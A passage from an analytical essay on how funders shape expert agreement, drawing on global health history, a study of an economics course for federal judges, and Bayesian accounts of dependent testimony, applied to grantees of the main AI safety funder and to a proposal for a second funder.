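Malaria ranked above the other two. In the full ranking it shared the top group with diarrhoeal diseases, measles, whooping cough, neonatal tetanus and schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. Respiratory infections killed a great many children but got only a medium priority, because Walsh and Warren thought the treatments were few, expensive and of doubtful value. They mentioned a project in India where penicillin injections had halved deaths among children with signs of pneumonia, but they wanted more evidence. A reader who trusted that result could have moved pneumonia up the list.

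Their case against broader care was less complete. They estimated that setting up basic health services in a model African district of 500,000 people would cost $2.5 million, or $5 a head, before salaries and drugs. They admitted they didn't know how many deaths this would prevent. So the comparison favoured vaccines and other single measures partly because researchers had already tested those separately.

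Warren, one of the two authors, worked for the Rockefeller Foundation, which had an interest in one of their recommendations. They proposed research as an inexpensive approach to diseases that nobody could yet control well, and Warren was a patron of such research. In *The Way We Were*, Panosian Dunavan and Rosenthal (2017) credit him with the existence of a division of geographic medicine at Tufts University.

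The foundation also helped the idea reach funders. According to *Health systems frameworks in their political context*, it organised a conference at Bellagio, Italy, in 1979 with the Ford Foundation and help from the World Bank. Senior officials from influential American development organisations attended. According to *An analysis of actions to promote health in underprivileged urban areas*, UNICEF, which had backed the Alma-Ata declaration, came to support the selective approach. Its money then went mainly to child health, and the UN's population fund paid for family planning. *Monitoring maternal and newborn health outcomes globally* reports that maternal care had received plenty of verbal support but no comparable funding.

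Fear of losing a Rockefeller grant is a poor explanation for UNICEF's change of mind, since UNICEF was itself a large source of money. The foundation paid for Warren's time and for a meeting of influential people, but the argument probably explains much of the change. The 1973 oil crisis and the recession that followed helped, because they had made governments reluctant to spend heavily on health. Many health professionals had also resisted the Alma-Ata programme. Health ministries that needed UNICEF's money, however, had a reason to run selective programmes whether or not they found Walsh and Warren convincing. An analysis that persuaded one organisation could therefore reach the next as a condition of funding.

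The selective approach remains disputed. Tollman, Doherty and Mulligan, in *General Primary Care*, judge it especially useful for campaigns to control or eradicate a disease. According to the abstract of *Comprehensive versus selective primary health care* (2004), it neglected the links between health and poverty, and preventable diseases were still a major problem after years of investment.

### An institute to count the harm

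Walsh and Warren had to piece their figures together from separate studies. In 2007 the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation paid to set up the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, which would produce such figures continually. The founding grant of $105 million was the largest gift the university had ever received, and the foundation gave another $279 million in 2017, according to *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health*.

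The institute measures the burden of a disease in *disability-adjusted life years* (DALYs), each of which is one lost year of healthy life:

DALYs = years lost to early death + (years lived with the illness × a weight for its severity)

Suppose one disease kills 1,000 children who would each have lived another 70 years, causing 70,000 DALYs, and another makes 500,000 people ill for a year. With a severity weight of 0.1, the second disease causes 50,000 DALYs and ranks below the first, but with a weight of 0.2 it causes 100,000 and ranks above it. The ranking therefore depends on a judgement about how bad an illness is, as well as on counts of the sick and the dead.

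Comparing diseases requires figures for all of them in the same unit. Few organisations can produce those, so an existing set of estimates is attractive even to people who have never dealt with the donor. *A genealogy of epidemiological reason* describes the institute's Global Burden of Disease project as critical to how epidemiologists now think. Foundations had paid for health statistics before. Between the two world wars, the Rockefeller Foundation funded weekly bulletins on epidemics that the League of Nations sent out by radio from Singapore.

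The Gates Foundation uses DALY-based evidence to choose its own grants and to evaluate the programmes it supports. Critics see this as circular, because the foundation also pays for the estimates that guide billions of dollars of its spending. According to *The role of global health partnerships in vaccine equity*, the foundation gave $3.2 billion in health aid in 2018, over 8% of the world total and more than any government except the American and British ones. But a donor that relies on estimates it funds also loses if they are wrong. The circularity is more worrying for harms that DALYs capture poorly, because neither the institute's figures nor the grants based on them would reveal the omission.

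Christopher Murray, the institute's first director, had worked at WHO, where judging treatments and ranking health systems were core tasks. He defended private funding by saying that member countries put pressure on WHO and that his institute would be free of it (McNeil, 2008, *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized*). Governments do have an interest in how their own health systems rank. The foundation has different interests, such as whether the diseases it spends most on appear to be declining, so having two producers of this analysis with different funders is safer than having either one alone.

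*Research capacity strengthening methods and meanings* summarises the political scientist Jeremy Shiffman's scheme, in which power in global health can be economic, epistemic (based on claims to expertise) or normative (based on claims to moral authority). People often recognise and question economic power but question the other two less. The first two kinds resemble reward power and expert power, and the institute is an example of how a donor can turn one into the other. The Gates Foundation funded the institute's expertise, but a health ministry that uses the estimates may never receive money from the foundation. When such users agree with the estimates, they are deferring or have been persuaded, although their agreement still depends on the donor's choice of what to measure.

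The language of power can also make reasonable influence sound sinister, since an institute with the best available figures should influence people. Writers in the field are often vague about what they mean by power. *Power in Global Health* reports that the phrases "power dynamics" and "power relations" appear in 5–8% of the abstracts it analysed, while more exact concepts such as epistemic power each appear in fewer than 1%.

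### The malaria chief's memorandum

In late 2007 Arata Kochi, the head of malaria at WHO, sent his director-general, Margaret Chan, a memorandum about the effect of the Gates Foundation's money on malaria scientists. McNeil reported its contents in the *New York Times* the following February. Kochi called the money crucial, but wrote that many of the world's leading malaria scientists were now "locked up in a 'cartel'" because their research funding was linked. Each had an interest in protecting the others' work, he said, so independent reviewers were getting harder to find.

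This differs from the usual charge of pressure because it doesn't require Kochi's scientists to have feared the donor, only to have avoided damaging projects that their own grants were tied to. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the qualified reviewers in a field belong to one funding network. If an agency picks three at random, the chance that all three belong to the network is about 51% (0.8³). If only 20% of reviewers belong, the chance is under 1%.

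The Gates Foundation had the money to create such a network. It had put about $1.2 billion into malaria research since 2000, roughly $150 million a year. In the late 1990s, all funders together had spent as little as $84 million a year.

Kochi's main example was giving babies an older malaria drug when they came for vaccinations at two, three and nine months. Early studies found about 25% fewer cases of malaria. But each dose protected a baby for only a month, the drug could cause rare and deadly reactions, and resistance to it was growing. WHO's scientists hesitated to recommend it. Kochi wrote that they met "intense and aggressive opposition" from the foundation and the scientists it supported.

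Scientists who believed in the treatment would also have fought for it, so the opposition doesn't show that funding motivated it. It would be stronger evidence if scientists with other funders had read the same trials and been much less impressed. Part of Kochi's complaint was that scientists with other funders were becoming hard to find.

Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health programme, rejected the memorandum's conclusions. He said the foundation didn't second-guess its scientists or hold them captive, and encouraged a lot of outside review. A spokeswoman for Chan called the memorandum the view of one department. She added that the committees that set WHO's policies also included scientists whom Gates didn't finance. Both replies describe procedures that someone could check by comparing the reviewers' names with the foundation's grants.

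Amir Attaran, a health policy expert in Ottawa, said that Kochi was right and that Gates-funded groups gave in to groupthink. He thought the scientists feared the foundation's malaria chief, Regina Rabinovich, more than they feared the foundation. Yamada called Attaran's description of her as autocratic "unfortunate and inaccurate". He prefaced his praise of her with "I'm not a grantee of hers", so he evidently knew that a grantee's praise would count for less.

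Kochi was admired for reorganising the fight against tuberculosis but lost that job, partly because he had offended donors including the Rockefeller Foundation. This could have made him resentful, but it also suggests that offending donors can damage a critic's career even at a United Nations agency. He also wasn't always careful with evidence. GiveWell's *Malaria “success story” questioned* (2009) passed on a complaint from the blog Aid Watch that he had rushed to the press a dubious report that child deaths from malaria had fallen by 50–60% in three African countries. Aid Watch said that the Gateses were still repeating those numbers after others had discredited them.

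The foundation's influence over which research people did is easier to see. Bill and Melinda Gates called for the eradication of malaria in 2007, and their foundation then emphasized a vaccine to stop mosquitoes from spreading the disease, according to KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation’s Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting Research*. A vaccinated person could still fall ill but would no longer infect mosquitoes. Yet hardly any experts expected malaria to disappear within the next few decades, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Elimination of Malaria May Not Be Feasible, Experts Warn* (2008), so a donor can evidently redirect a field's work without changing its forecasts.

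### Two weeks of economics for federal judges

American federal judges are appointed for life, so a donor can't threaten their income. Between 1976 and 1998, almost half of them took an intensive two-week economics course founded by the legal scholar Henry Manne and funded largely by businesses and conservative foundations. Manne raised some of the money by writing to eleven large corporations about antitrust law, the law against monopolies and price-fixing, and each gave $10,000.

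Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, studied what happened to the judges' rulings. They couldn't simply compare judges who went with judges who never did, because the two groups already differed. Instead they compared judges who had attended with colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. The organisers took applicants in the order they applied, and for about a decade they had more applicants than places. Which year a judge attended was therefore partly an accident. Courts also assign cases to judges more or less at random, so colleagues on one court in one year get similar cases. In simplified form, the model is:

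ruling = judge's usual tendency + court's tendency that year + *γ* × (1 if the judge has attended, 0 if not)

The first two terms remove lasting differences between judges and changes that affect the whole court, leaving *γ*, the change that follows the course.

| Outcome | Change after the course |
|---|---|
| Appeal judges' votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up 16–17 percentage points |
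| Trial judges' use of prison sentences | Up about 6 points |
| Prison sentences for crimes other than drug offences | Up 8 points |
| Prison sentences for drug offences | Up 4 points, not statistically significant |

Judges also used more economics vocabulary in their opinions. Their use of statistical language didn't increase, so they seem to have learned the concepts of economics but not its methods.

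The results for prison sentences are a sign that the ideas themselves mattered. The course said little about criminal law, and its business donors had no obvious stake in sentencing. But economists of the period often argued that harsher punishment deters crime, and a judge who accepted that could apply it in sentencing without being told to. The increase was smaller for drug offences, and Milton Friedman, one of the lecturers, always started with the case for legalising recreational drugs. This pattern fits a change of mind about particular arguments better than a general wish to please conservatives, though the gap between 4 and 8 points is too uncertain to be strong evidence.

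The antitrust cases provide similar evidence. Manne had used antitrust to raise money, but the study found no clear change in those cases. This is only weak evidence against an effect, because only about 100 cases were available, but it doesn't support the idea that the corporations' money got them the rulings they wanted.

The money did help, by paying for a beachside hotel for the judges and their families and bringing in famous teachers, some of them liberals. George Priest, who often taught on the course, recalled that Manne kept the liberal economists to harmless subjects. The judges therefore heard a selection of real economics. They also had other incentives to go along with what they were taught, though much weaker ones than a salary. Trial judges who attended seem to have become more likely to win promotion under Republican presidents, and Republican appointees who attended were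 more likely to join the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network.

Ash and colleagues also warn that some judges may have begun voting against agencies more often before they attended the course. That pattern disappears in several variations of the analysis, but they can't rule out that judges who were already turning conservative signed up. The result for agencies disappears if the analysis gives equal weight to each case instead of to each judge in each year. Since the comparison leaves out judges who never attended, it can't show how the course would have affected them.

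To compare the course with other attempts at persuasion, Ash and colleagues used their lowest estimate of its effect on economic cases, a rise of 5 points in conservative votes from a starting rate of 46%:

0.05 / (1 − 0.46) ≈ 9%

After two weeks of teaching, about 9% of the votes that would otherwise not have been conservative became conservative. Similar calculations give 11.6% for the effect of Fox News on Republican voting, and 19.5% for the effect of a ten-week subscription to the *Washington Post* on Democratic voting. So teaching can change professional decisions about as much as partisan news changes votes, even without any power over the audience's income. Even if AI safety grantees had lived on independent salaries, the funder's reports could still have changed many of their minds.

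### Rival analysts, open data and other funders

Coefficient Giving, the main funder of AI safety, also spends heavily on programmes that GiveWell recommends. GiveWell estimates how much good a programme does per dollar, as a multiple of a fixed benchmark, and looks for programmes above a threshold. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised that year's allocation for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, more than twice what GiveWell had directed from all its donors in 2025. GiveWell lowered its threshold that year from eight times the benchmark to six. Its analysis ranks programmes, and the amount of money determines how far down the ranking the grants go. Coefficient Giving grew out of GiveWell, so its confidence in GiveWell is not an independent endorsement. But GiveWell publishes its calculations, and outsiders can check inputs such as the price of a bed net far sooner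 than anyone can check a probability of AI catastrophe.

Publishing an analysis's reasoning and calculations helps most when someone has a reason to check them. Readers could dispute the priority Walsh and Warren gave pneumonia because the reasons were published. They have disputed the larger choice between selective and comprehensive care for almost half a century, as *Resolving the vertical versus horizontal conundrum* notes. UNICEF's agreement is more informative because critics were making the opposite case at the time. Publication helps less when readers share the author's choice of what to count, since they can recalculate every DALY without asking whether DALYs are the right unit.

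Criticism also improved the research on judges. Crooked Timber's *Law and Economics* (2018) quoted a draft that credited the course with 28–42% of the rise in judicial conservatism. By 2024, Ash, Chen and Naidu had put that share at about 10%, using their most cautious estimate. The abstract of Ash, Chen and Naidu (2022) listed laxer antitrust enforcement among the main findings, but the abstract of the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* (Ash, Chen and Naidu 2026) doesn't mention antitrust. Three anonymous referees and many seminar audiences had commented on the work, and they didn't depend on the researchers for grants.

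Kochi feared that malaria research was losing critics of that kind. A second funder would have helped only if it had paid people outside the existing network, because a scientist with two donors can still be reluctant to criticise a colleague whose project is tied to his own.

The judges' secure income protected them from pressure, but not from hearing a one-sided selection of economics. Their agreement was probably sincere, but it is little evidence of whether the agencies deserved to lose more often. A rival course taught by people Manne's donors hadn't paid would have tested the ideas better than the judges' independence did.

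## How much the agreement of grantees counts as evidence

Like the judges on Henry Manne's course, grantees could agree sincerely without their agreement being good evidence. Suppose they all read Cotra's report on timelines, found it convincing and said so. Their agreement would give others a reason to believe the report only if they would have been less likely to agree had it been wrong.

### Followers and rumours

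In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered a layperson who has to choose between two experts and notices that one has more supporters. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but someone who already knows what he thinks learns nothing more from them.

Goldman proved this with Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change the odds that a claim is true. We multiply the odds by the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If X believes a claim and then Y does too, the multiplier is:

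[P(X believes it, if true) / P(X believes it, if false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if true) / P(Y agrees with X, if false)]

The second fraction measures how much evidence Y's agreement adds. If Y always follows X, the fraction is 1/1, so Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if Y goes along with X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong, because the fraction is then 0.8/0.8, which is also 1.

Rumours can also make one person's opinion look like the agreement of many. In a comment on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, someone recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told them that AI was about to reach a certain threshold. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so. The commenter traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. It came true about a year later, but it was still one person's prediction, so hearing it repeated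 should not have made anyone more confident in it.

Goldman described two ways in which Y's agreement with X can add evidence. Y can reach the belief independently, for example by running a different experiment. Or Y can listen to X's reasons, think of objections that X never considered, and find that the reasons withstand them. A grantee who starts from the funder's report can only do the second, and she can be sincerely persuaded without doing it. If she would have found a subtly mistaken version of the report just as convincing, her agreement adds no evidence, even if she followed every step.

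### Copying with and without checking

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that people who depend on a source can still add evidence. Barnett explains her argument in *Belief Dependence* with the example of a logic exam. You look at the answers of three classmates who are about equally good at logic. Anna has one answer and Beth and Chad have another, but you saw Chad copy from Beth. It seems obvious that his answer shouldn't count.

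Lackey thought a copied answer can count as extra evidence, depending on how the person copied it. If he checked Beth's answer first, two people have examined it and only one has examined Anna's. If he only satisfied himself that Beth was good at logic, you learn that somebody else judged her reliable. His answer adds nothing only if he repeated hers without doing either. On this view, a grantee who trusts Cotra after looking carefully at her earlier work makes her forecast slightly more credible, even if the grantee never reads the report.

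Barnett accepts most of these verdicts but explains them differently. In his view, a second opinion adds nothing if an outsider could have predicted it with certainty from the first. If Chad always double-checks Beth's answers but never changes one, his checking is worthless to you. Suppose instead that he corrects half of her mistakes and never spoils a correct answer. If Beth is right five times out of six, the odds on her answer are 5 to 1 before he checks it. Her correct answers always survive his check and her wrong ones survive half the time, so his agreement doubles the odds to 10 to 1. The probability that she is right rises from 83% to 91%.

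In the case where Chad only vetted Beth, Barnett points out that Chad's copying adds no evidence beyond the vetting. If Chad fell ill and missed the exam, his good opinion of Beth would be just as informative. By the same reasoning, a grantee who trusts Cotra's work would help outsiders more by saying why she trusts it than by repeating the date 2050.

People's opinions can count as one even if they have never met or copied one another. Barnett imagines millions of people who tell a chicken's sex from its strut and one person who tells it from the way the chicken moves its head. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. When the methods disagree about a chicken, the millions' shared answer is no stronger evidence than the one person's. Ten researchers who run Cotra's model with her inputs are like the millions, because they will all get the same date. A researcher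 who replaces an input after investigating it contributes a judgement of her own.

### Ten endorsements

According to *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement*, philosophers on both sides of a related debate have argued about dependence without estimating how much harm it does. The example below uses invented numbers to illustrate how large the harm could be.

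Ten grantees endorse a report. Call the report correct if it has no mistake that would change its conclusion much. Each grantee would endorse a correct report with probability 0.9, and each really checks it, so that a wrong report gets past her with probability 0.5. One endorsement multiplies the odds that the report is correct by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. All ten together multiply them by:

(0.9 / 0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 357

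An outsider who gave the report a 10% chance of being correct should now give it about 98%.

Now suppose each grantee has a 40% chance of being someone who would endorse the report with probability 0.9 whether it was correct or not, and the outsider can't tell who these people are. A wrong report then gets past a grantee with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66, and ten endorsements multiply the odds by:

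(0.9 / 0.66)¹⁰ ≈ 22

The outsider should raise her probability from 10% to about 71%. If she knew which four were uncritical, she could count only the other six, which would give a multiplier of 1.8⁶ ≈ 34. If all ten were uncritical, the multiplier would be 1, and she should stay at 10%.

Dissent is much stronger evidence than endorsement here, because a careful reader seldom rejects a correct report. If seven of ten careful grantees endorse the report and three reject it, the multiplier is 1.8⁷ × (0.1/0.5)³ ≈ 0.5, so the outsider should become less confident. If the three who reject it keep quiet, she multiplies the odds by 61 instead and becomes far too confident.

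Selection can weaken the evidence just as much, even if everyone is careful and honest. An outsider who knows that the funder picks people who agree with it could have predicted all ten endorsements, so by Barnett's test they give her almost no evidence.

### Mistakes that everyone shares

The calculation multiplies ten fractions together, which is valid only if the grantees' endorsements are independent given whether the report is correct. This means that if we already know whether the report is correct, learning that one grantee endorsed it doesn't change the probability that the next one will.

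In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) explain why people's opinions can fail to be independent even if they never influence one another. Jurors might all be more lenient on a sunny day, so even if we know the defendant is innocent, one juror's vote is a clue to the weather and therefore to the other votes. Shared misleading evidence does more harm. If a pregnancy test gives a rare false negative, all the doctors who rely on it will probably be wrong.

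In the best-known theorem about group judgement, Condorcet showed that if voters are independent and each is right more often than not, a large enough majority is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a version that allows for misleading evidence. They call a problem easy if the evidence and circumstances make each person likely to be right, and hard if the evidence and circumstances make each person likely to be wrong. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches the proportion of problems that are easy. Suppose 70% are easy, and each person is right 60% of the time on easy problems and 40% on hard ones. One person is then right 54% of the time, and the majority in a group of one million is right about 70% of the time, as is the majority in a group of two million.

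The ten grantees can have the same trouble. Suppose one wrong report in five contains a mistake that nobody in the field can see, so it gets past each grantee with probability 0.9. Other wrong reports get past with probability 0.4. On average a wrong report still gets past a grantee half the time, so each of them looks exactly as careful as before. But the multiplier for ten endorsements is now:

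0.9¹⁰ / (0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.8 × 0.4¹⁰) ≈ 5

The figure would still be 5 with a thousand grantees, because nearly all the wrong reports that ten readers fail to catch contain the mistake that readers can't see.

| Ten grantees endorse a report | Odds multiplied by | Outsider's probability, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| All check it independently | 357 | 98% |
| Each has a 40% chance of being uncritical | 22 | 71% |
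| All check it, but share a blind spot | 5 | 36% |
| All are uncritical | 1 | 10% |

With these numbers, a shared blind spot weakens the evidence from grantees' agreement more than a 40% chance that each grantee is uncritical. The one-in-five chance of a blind spot is as arbitrary as the other numbers, but grantees' trust in long theoretical arguments, which the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study didn't share, is an obvious candidate. If the sceptics are right, grantees won't discover this blind spot by checking each step of Carlsmith's argument more carefully. Goldman suggested another kind of shared bias, in which a whole research community habitually exaggerates the strength of its evidence, especially to outsiders, because this helps it get funding. Asking more members of the community would not reveal the exaggeration.

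### Fear and trust do the same damage

The calculation doesn't depend on why the uncritical grantees endorse the report. Whether they fear losing their grants or admire the author and see no need to check, they would endorse a wrong report as readily as a correct one, so pressure and uncritical deference weaken agreement as evidence equally. This matters to the dispute about Open Philanthropy's grantees because some of the funder's defenders, such as the former CHAI researcher, attribute conformity to its reputation instead of its money. If they are right, the grantees aren't conforming under pressure from the funder, but their agreement is no more informative.

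Pressure and deference are very different morally. A funder that makes people afraid to speak has wronged them, even if it did so carelessly. A grantee who defers to a specialist has usually done nothing wrong, and may be more accurate than if she had trusted her own judgement.

Pressure and deference also need different remedies. A grantee under pressure may have found the mistake in the report and kept quiet, in which case an anonymous survey or a second funder might bring out the criticism. A grantee who deferred has no criticism to reveal because she hasn't checked the report. She needs time to check it and a reason to think that doing so is part of her job.

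Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* gives an example of the first kind from genetics. In 1956 leading geneticists wrote a report for the US National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of atomic radiation. They disagreed seriously about what dose was safe, but they presented a united front because they worried that physicists would otherwise claim to be the experts on radiation safety, and because they thought the public couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty. Neither reason had anything to do with which dose was safe, so the report's unanimity was no evidence about that. Miller lists the hope of material support among other reasons experts may hide their disagreements.

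### When a consensus indicates knowledge

An outsider can seldom find out how each expert reached her opinion, so philosophers have looked for signs that are easier to observe. *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus* (Godfrey 2025) quotes at length from Aviezer Tucker's book *Our Knowledge of the Past*. Tucker says that the people who agree should be uncoerced, numerous, and too different from one another for a shared bias to explain their agreement, while the dissenters should be similar enough for a particular bias to explain their dissent. His example is evolution. People of many faiths and none accept it, while nearly all creationists are American Protestants who read the Bible literally.

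Tucker warns that a small group can't be diverse enough for its agreement to count as evidence. Four scientists who agree may be a professor, her assistant, her former student and a junior colleague who needs her vote to get tenure. The junior colleague resembles a grantee under pressure. Tucker thinks that when only a handful of people are competent to judge a question, they may well know the answer, but an outsider has to follow their reasoning to tell whether they do. This applies to Karnofsky's 2016 estimate, which rested mainly on three friends' unpublished reasoning.

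The field is now much larger, and Tucker says that a group of hundreds of people from different places, institutions and professions is usually large enough. But AI safety grantees meet his other conditions less well, since many came from effective altruism, read the same few authors and depend on one funder. The dissenters are a mixed group. Some are much less worried than the funder's staff were and others much more, so no single bias could explain all their views. The machine-learning researchers in AI Impacts' surveys are more varied than grantees, and their views are better evidence in that respect, though many of them had thought little about the question.

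Miller's own conditions put more weight on the evidence. The people who agree should share standards of evidence and be socially diverse, and their view should rest on several different kinds of evidence that point the same way. Miller also rejects Tucker's earlier claim that a consensus must be complete, since a few scientists still deny that HIV causes AIDS. The funder's staff did try different methods of estimating AI timelines, such as comparisons with the brain and the record of other technologies. The results would be stronger evidence if people outside the organisation had developed each method separately.

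One commenter on Godfrey's post called Tucker's conditions bad advice, because a faction that has captured a field can distort such signs, and said people should check the basis for the consensus. Another thought the conditions only shift the argument from whether a claim is true to whether its supporters are diverse enough. Both objections are fair, but someone without time to work through Carlsmith's six premises has to rely on something else, and can at least find out who funds the people who endorse them.

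### Saying what one thought before deferring

The easiest remedy is for people to say what they would believe if they set other people's opinions aside. The forum user Sam similarly recommended in 2022, before running a survey of whom people defer to, that anyone who reports a timeline say whose it is. Commenters on Sam's post distinguished an "independent impression", which may use anyone's arguments but not their authority, from an overall view that takes into account who believes what.

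The difference between researchers' own answers and their overall views, which take account of what others think, matters because the best policy for an individual can be bad for the group. Suppose 101 researchers would each be right 60% of the time on their own, and one well-known expert is right 80% of the time. Each researcher does better by adopting the expert's answer. But if they all do, the majority is right only 80% of the time, whereas a majority of their independent answers would be right about 98% of the time. They can get both benefits by reporting their own answers and acting on their overall views.

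The main drawback is the effort, since forming an impression worth reporting can take weeks. It is also hard to do honestly. One forecaster tries to give numbers close to what he would believe without deferring to others, but says he can't fully separate his own view from deference because his views come from talking to many people. An emphasis on independence might also encourage people to ignore outsiders who know something useful. A commenter on Sam's post described "anti-deference", in which people in AI safety become more confident of short timelines when a critic they don't respect argues for long ones, which makes them as predictable as followers.

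Another commenter proposed a way to measure the problem. Researchers would ask people for a probability, show them somebody else's, ask again, and compare how much their answer changed with how much it should have changed under a simple model of rational updating. The other person could be a specialist, a professor in another field or a layperson. In a version for grantees, researchers could in some cases tell them that the other person works for their funder.

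### Funders who keep quiet and critics they pay

A funder can also reduce deference by keeping its staff's opinions private, as an Open Philanthropy employee did when a CHAI researcher asked for one. Grantees can't repeat an estimate they haven't heard, but they can still guess it from past grants, perhaps wrongly. If staff also withheld their reasons, nobody else could check them, and mistakes like the one in Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress would stay hidden for longer. It would make more sense for staff to ask grantees for their estimates first and publish their own afterwards, which would only delay publication by a few weeks.

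Paying people to attack a report costs more, but a good critic is worth several ordinary readers. In the invented example, a critic would endorse a correct report with probability 0.9 and a wrong one with probability only 0.2. Her endorsement multiplies the odds that the report is correct by 4.5, about as much as two and a half endorsements from grantees who would endorse half of all wrong reports. A critic with a different background may also see a mistake that everyone in the field would miss, however many grantees read the report.

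Paying someone to review a report provides useful evidence only if she could have endorsed it. Barnett imagines a version of Chad who always writes the opposite of Beth's answer. His disagreement is as predictable as his agreement would be if he always copied her, and so is that of a reviewer who earns her fee by finding fault. The funder should therefore pay the same fee whatever she concludes, and outsiders should give her arguments more weight than her verdict. Goldman suggests that outsiders who can't follow the technical details look at whether each side answers the other's points. If the author rebuts every objection and the critic doesn't answer the rebuttals, that is some evidence that the author knows more, though a skilled debater can create the same impression. Open Philanthropy made this comparison possible by publishing Carlsmith's replies beside the reviews of his report.

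Who pays the critic still matters. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have tested more promising drugs, but someone who read only the studies they sponsored would still have seen few unfavourable conclusions. A funder could avoid some suspicion of bias by giving the money to an outside body and letting it choose the reviewers.

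### Two Coefficient Givings

In July 2026 an adviser to wealthy donors argued that creating a second funder the size of Coefficient Giving would be better than doubling Coefficient Giving, and saw the expected wealth from AI companies as a rare chance to do so. Many grantees have no other funder that could replace most of their income, so one grant-maker's decision can determine whether they survive, and its blind spots become the field's. The adviser had also sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. This is first-hand evidence that grantees try to anticipate the funder's views, but it concerns their plans, not their beliefs, and the adviser works in several fields besides AI. The adviser also runs a small fund and a business advising donors, both of which could gain from the proposal, and told readers to discount the argument accordingly.

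A second funder could make grantees' agreement more informative. In the invented example, suppose half of the uncritical endorsements come from fear, and the frightened grantees would check the report properly if they could get money elsewhere. Each grantee's chance of being uncritical then falls from 40% to 20%, and ten endorsements multiply the odds by about 81 instead of 22. Endorsements that come from deference would remain, as would any shared blind spot.

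The proposal lists several possible objections. Experienced grant-makers are scarce, so a new organisation might poach them from the old one, and its early grants would probably be worse. The two funders might both pay for the same project by mistake. They might also hire people with the same views, in which case the second funder would not add an independent opinion. The adviser answered that there are also talented people outside effective altruism. That is true, but a new funder would have to look for them deliberately.

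The unilateralist's curse is a more serious objection. When several funders can each act alone, a harmful project needs approval from only the most optimistic of them. If each funder has a 5% chance of wrongly approving such a project, the chance that at least one of fifteen independent funders approves it is about 54% (1 − 0.95¹⁵). The risk is greatest in AI safety, where a project meant to help could speed up the development of dangerous systems. But a single funder can also make a harmful grant, and it has no other funder of equal standing to dissuade it.

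The adviser expected fewer than fifteen funders of comparable size and suggested that they compare notes before acting alone. That would reduce the danger, but funders that discuss every application will tend to reach the same conclusions, and they may hear why one of them rejected an applicant. They could keep some independence by writing down their assessments before sharing them, and by sharing only concerns about possible harm. If an applicant's forecast annoyed one funder, the next would then still assess the applicant without knowing that.
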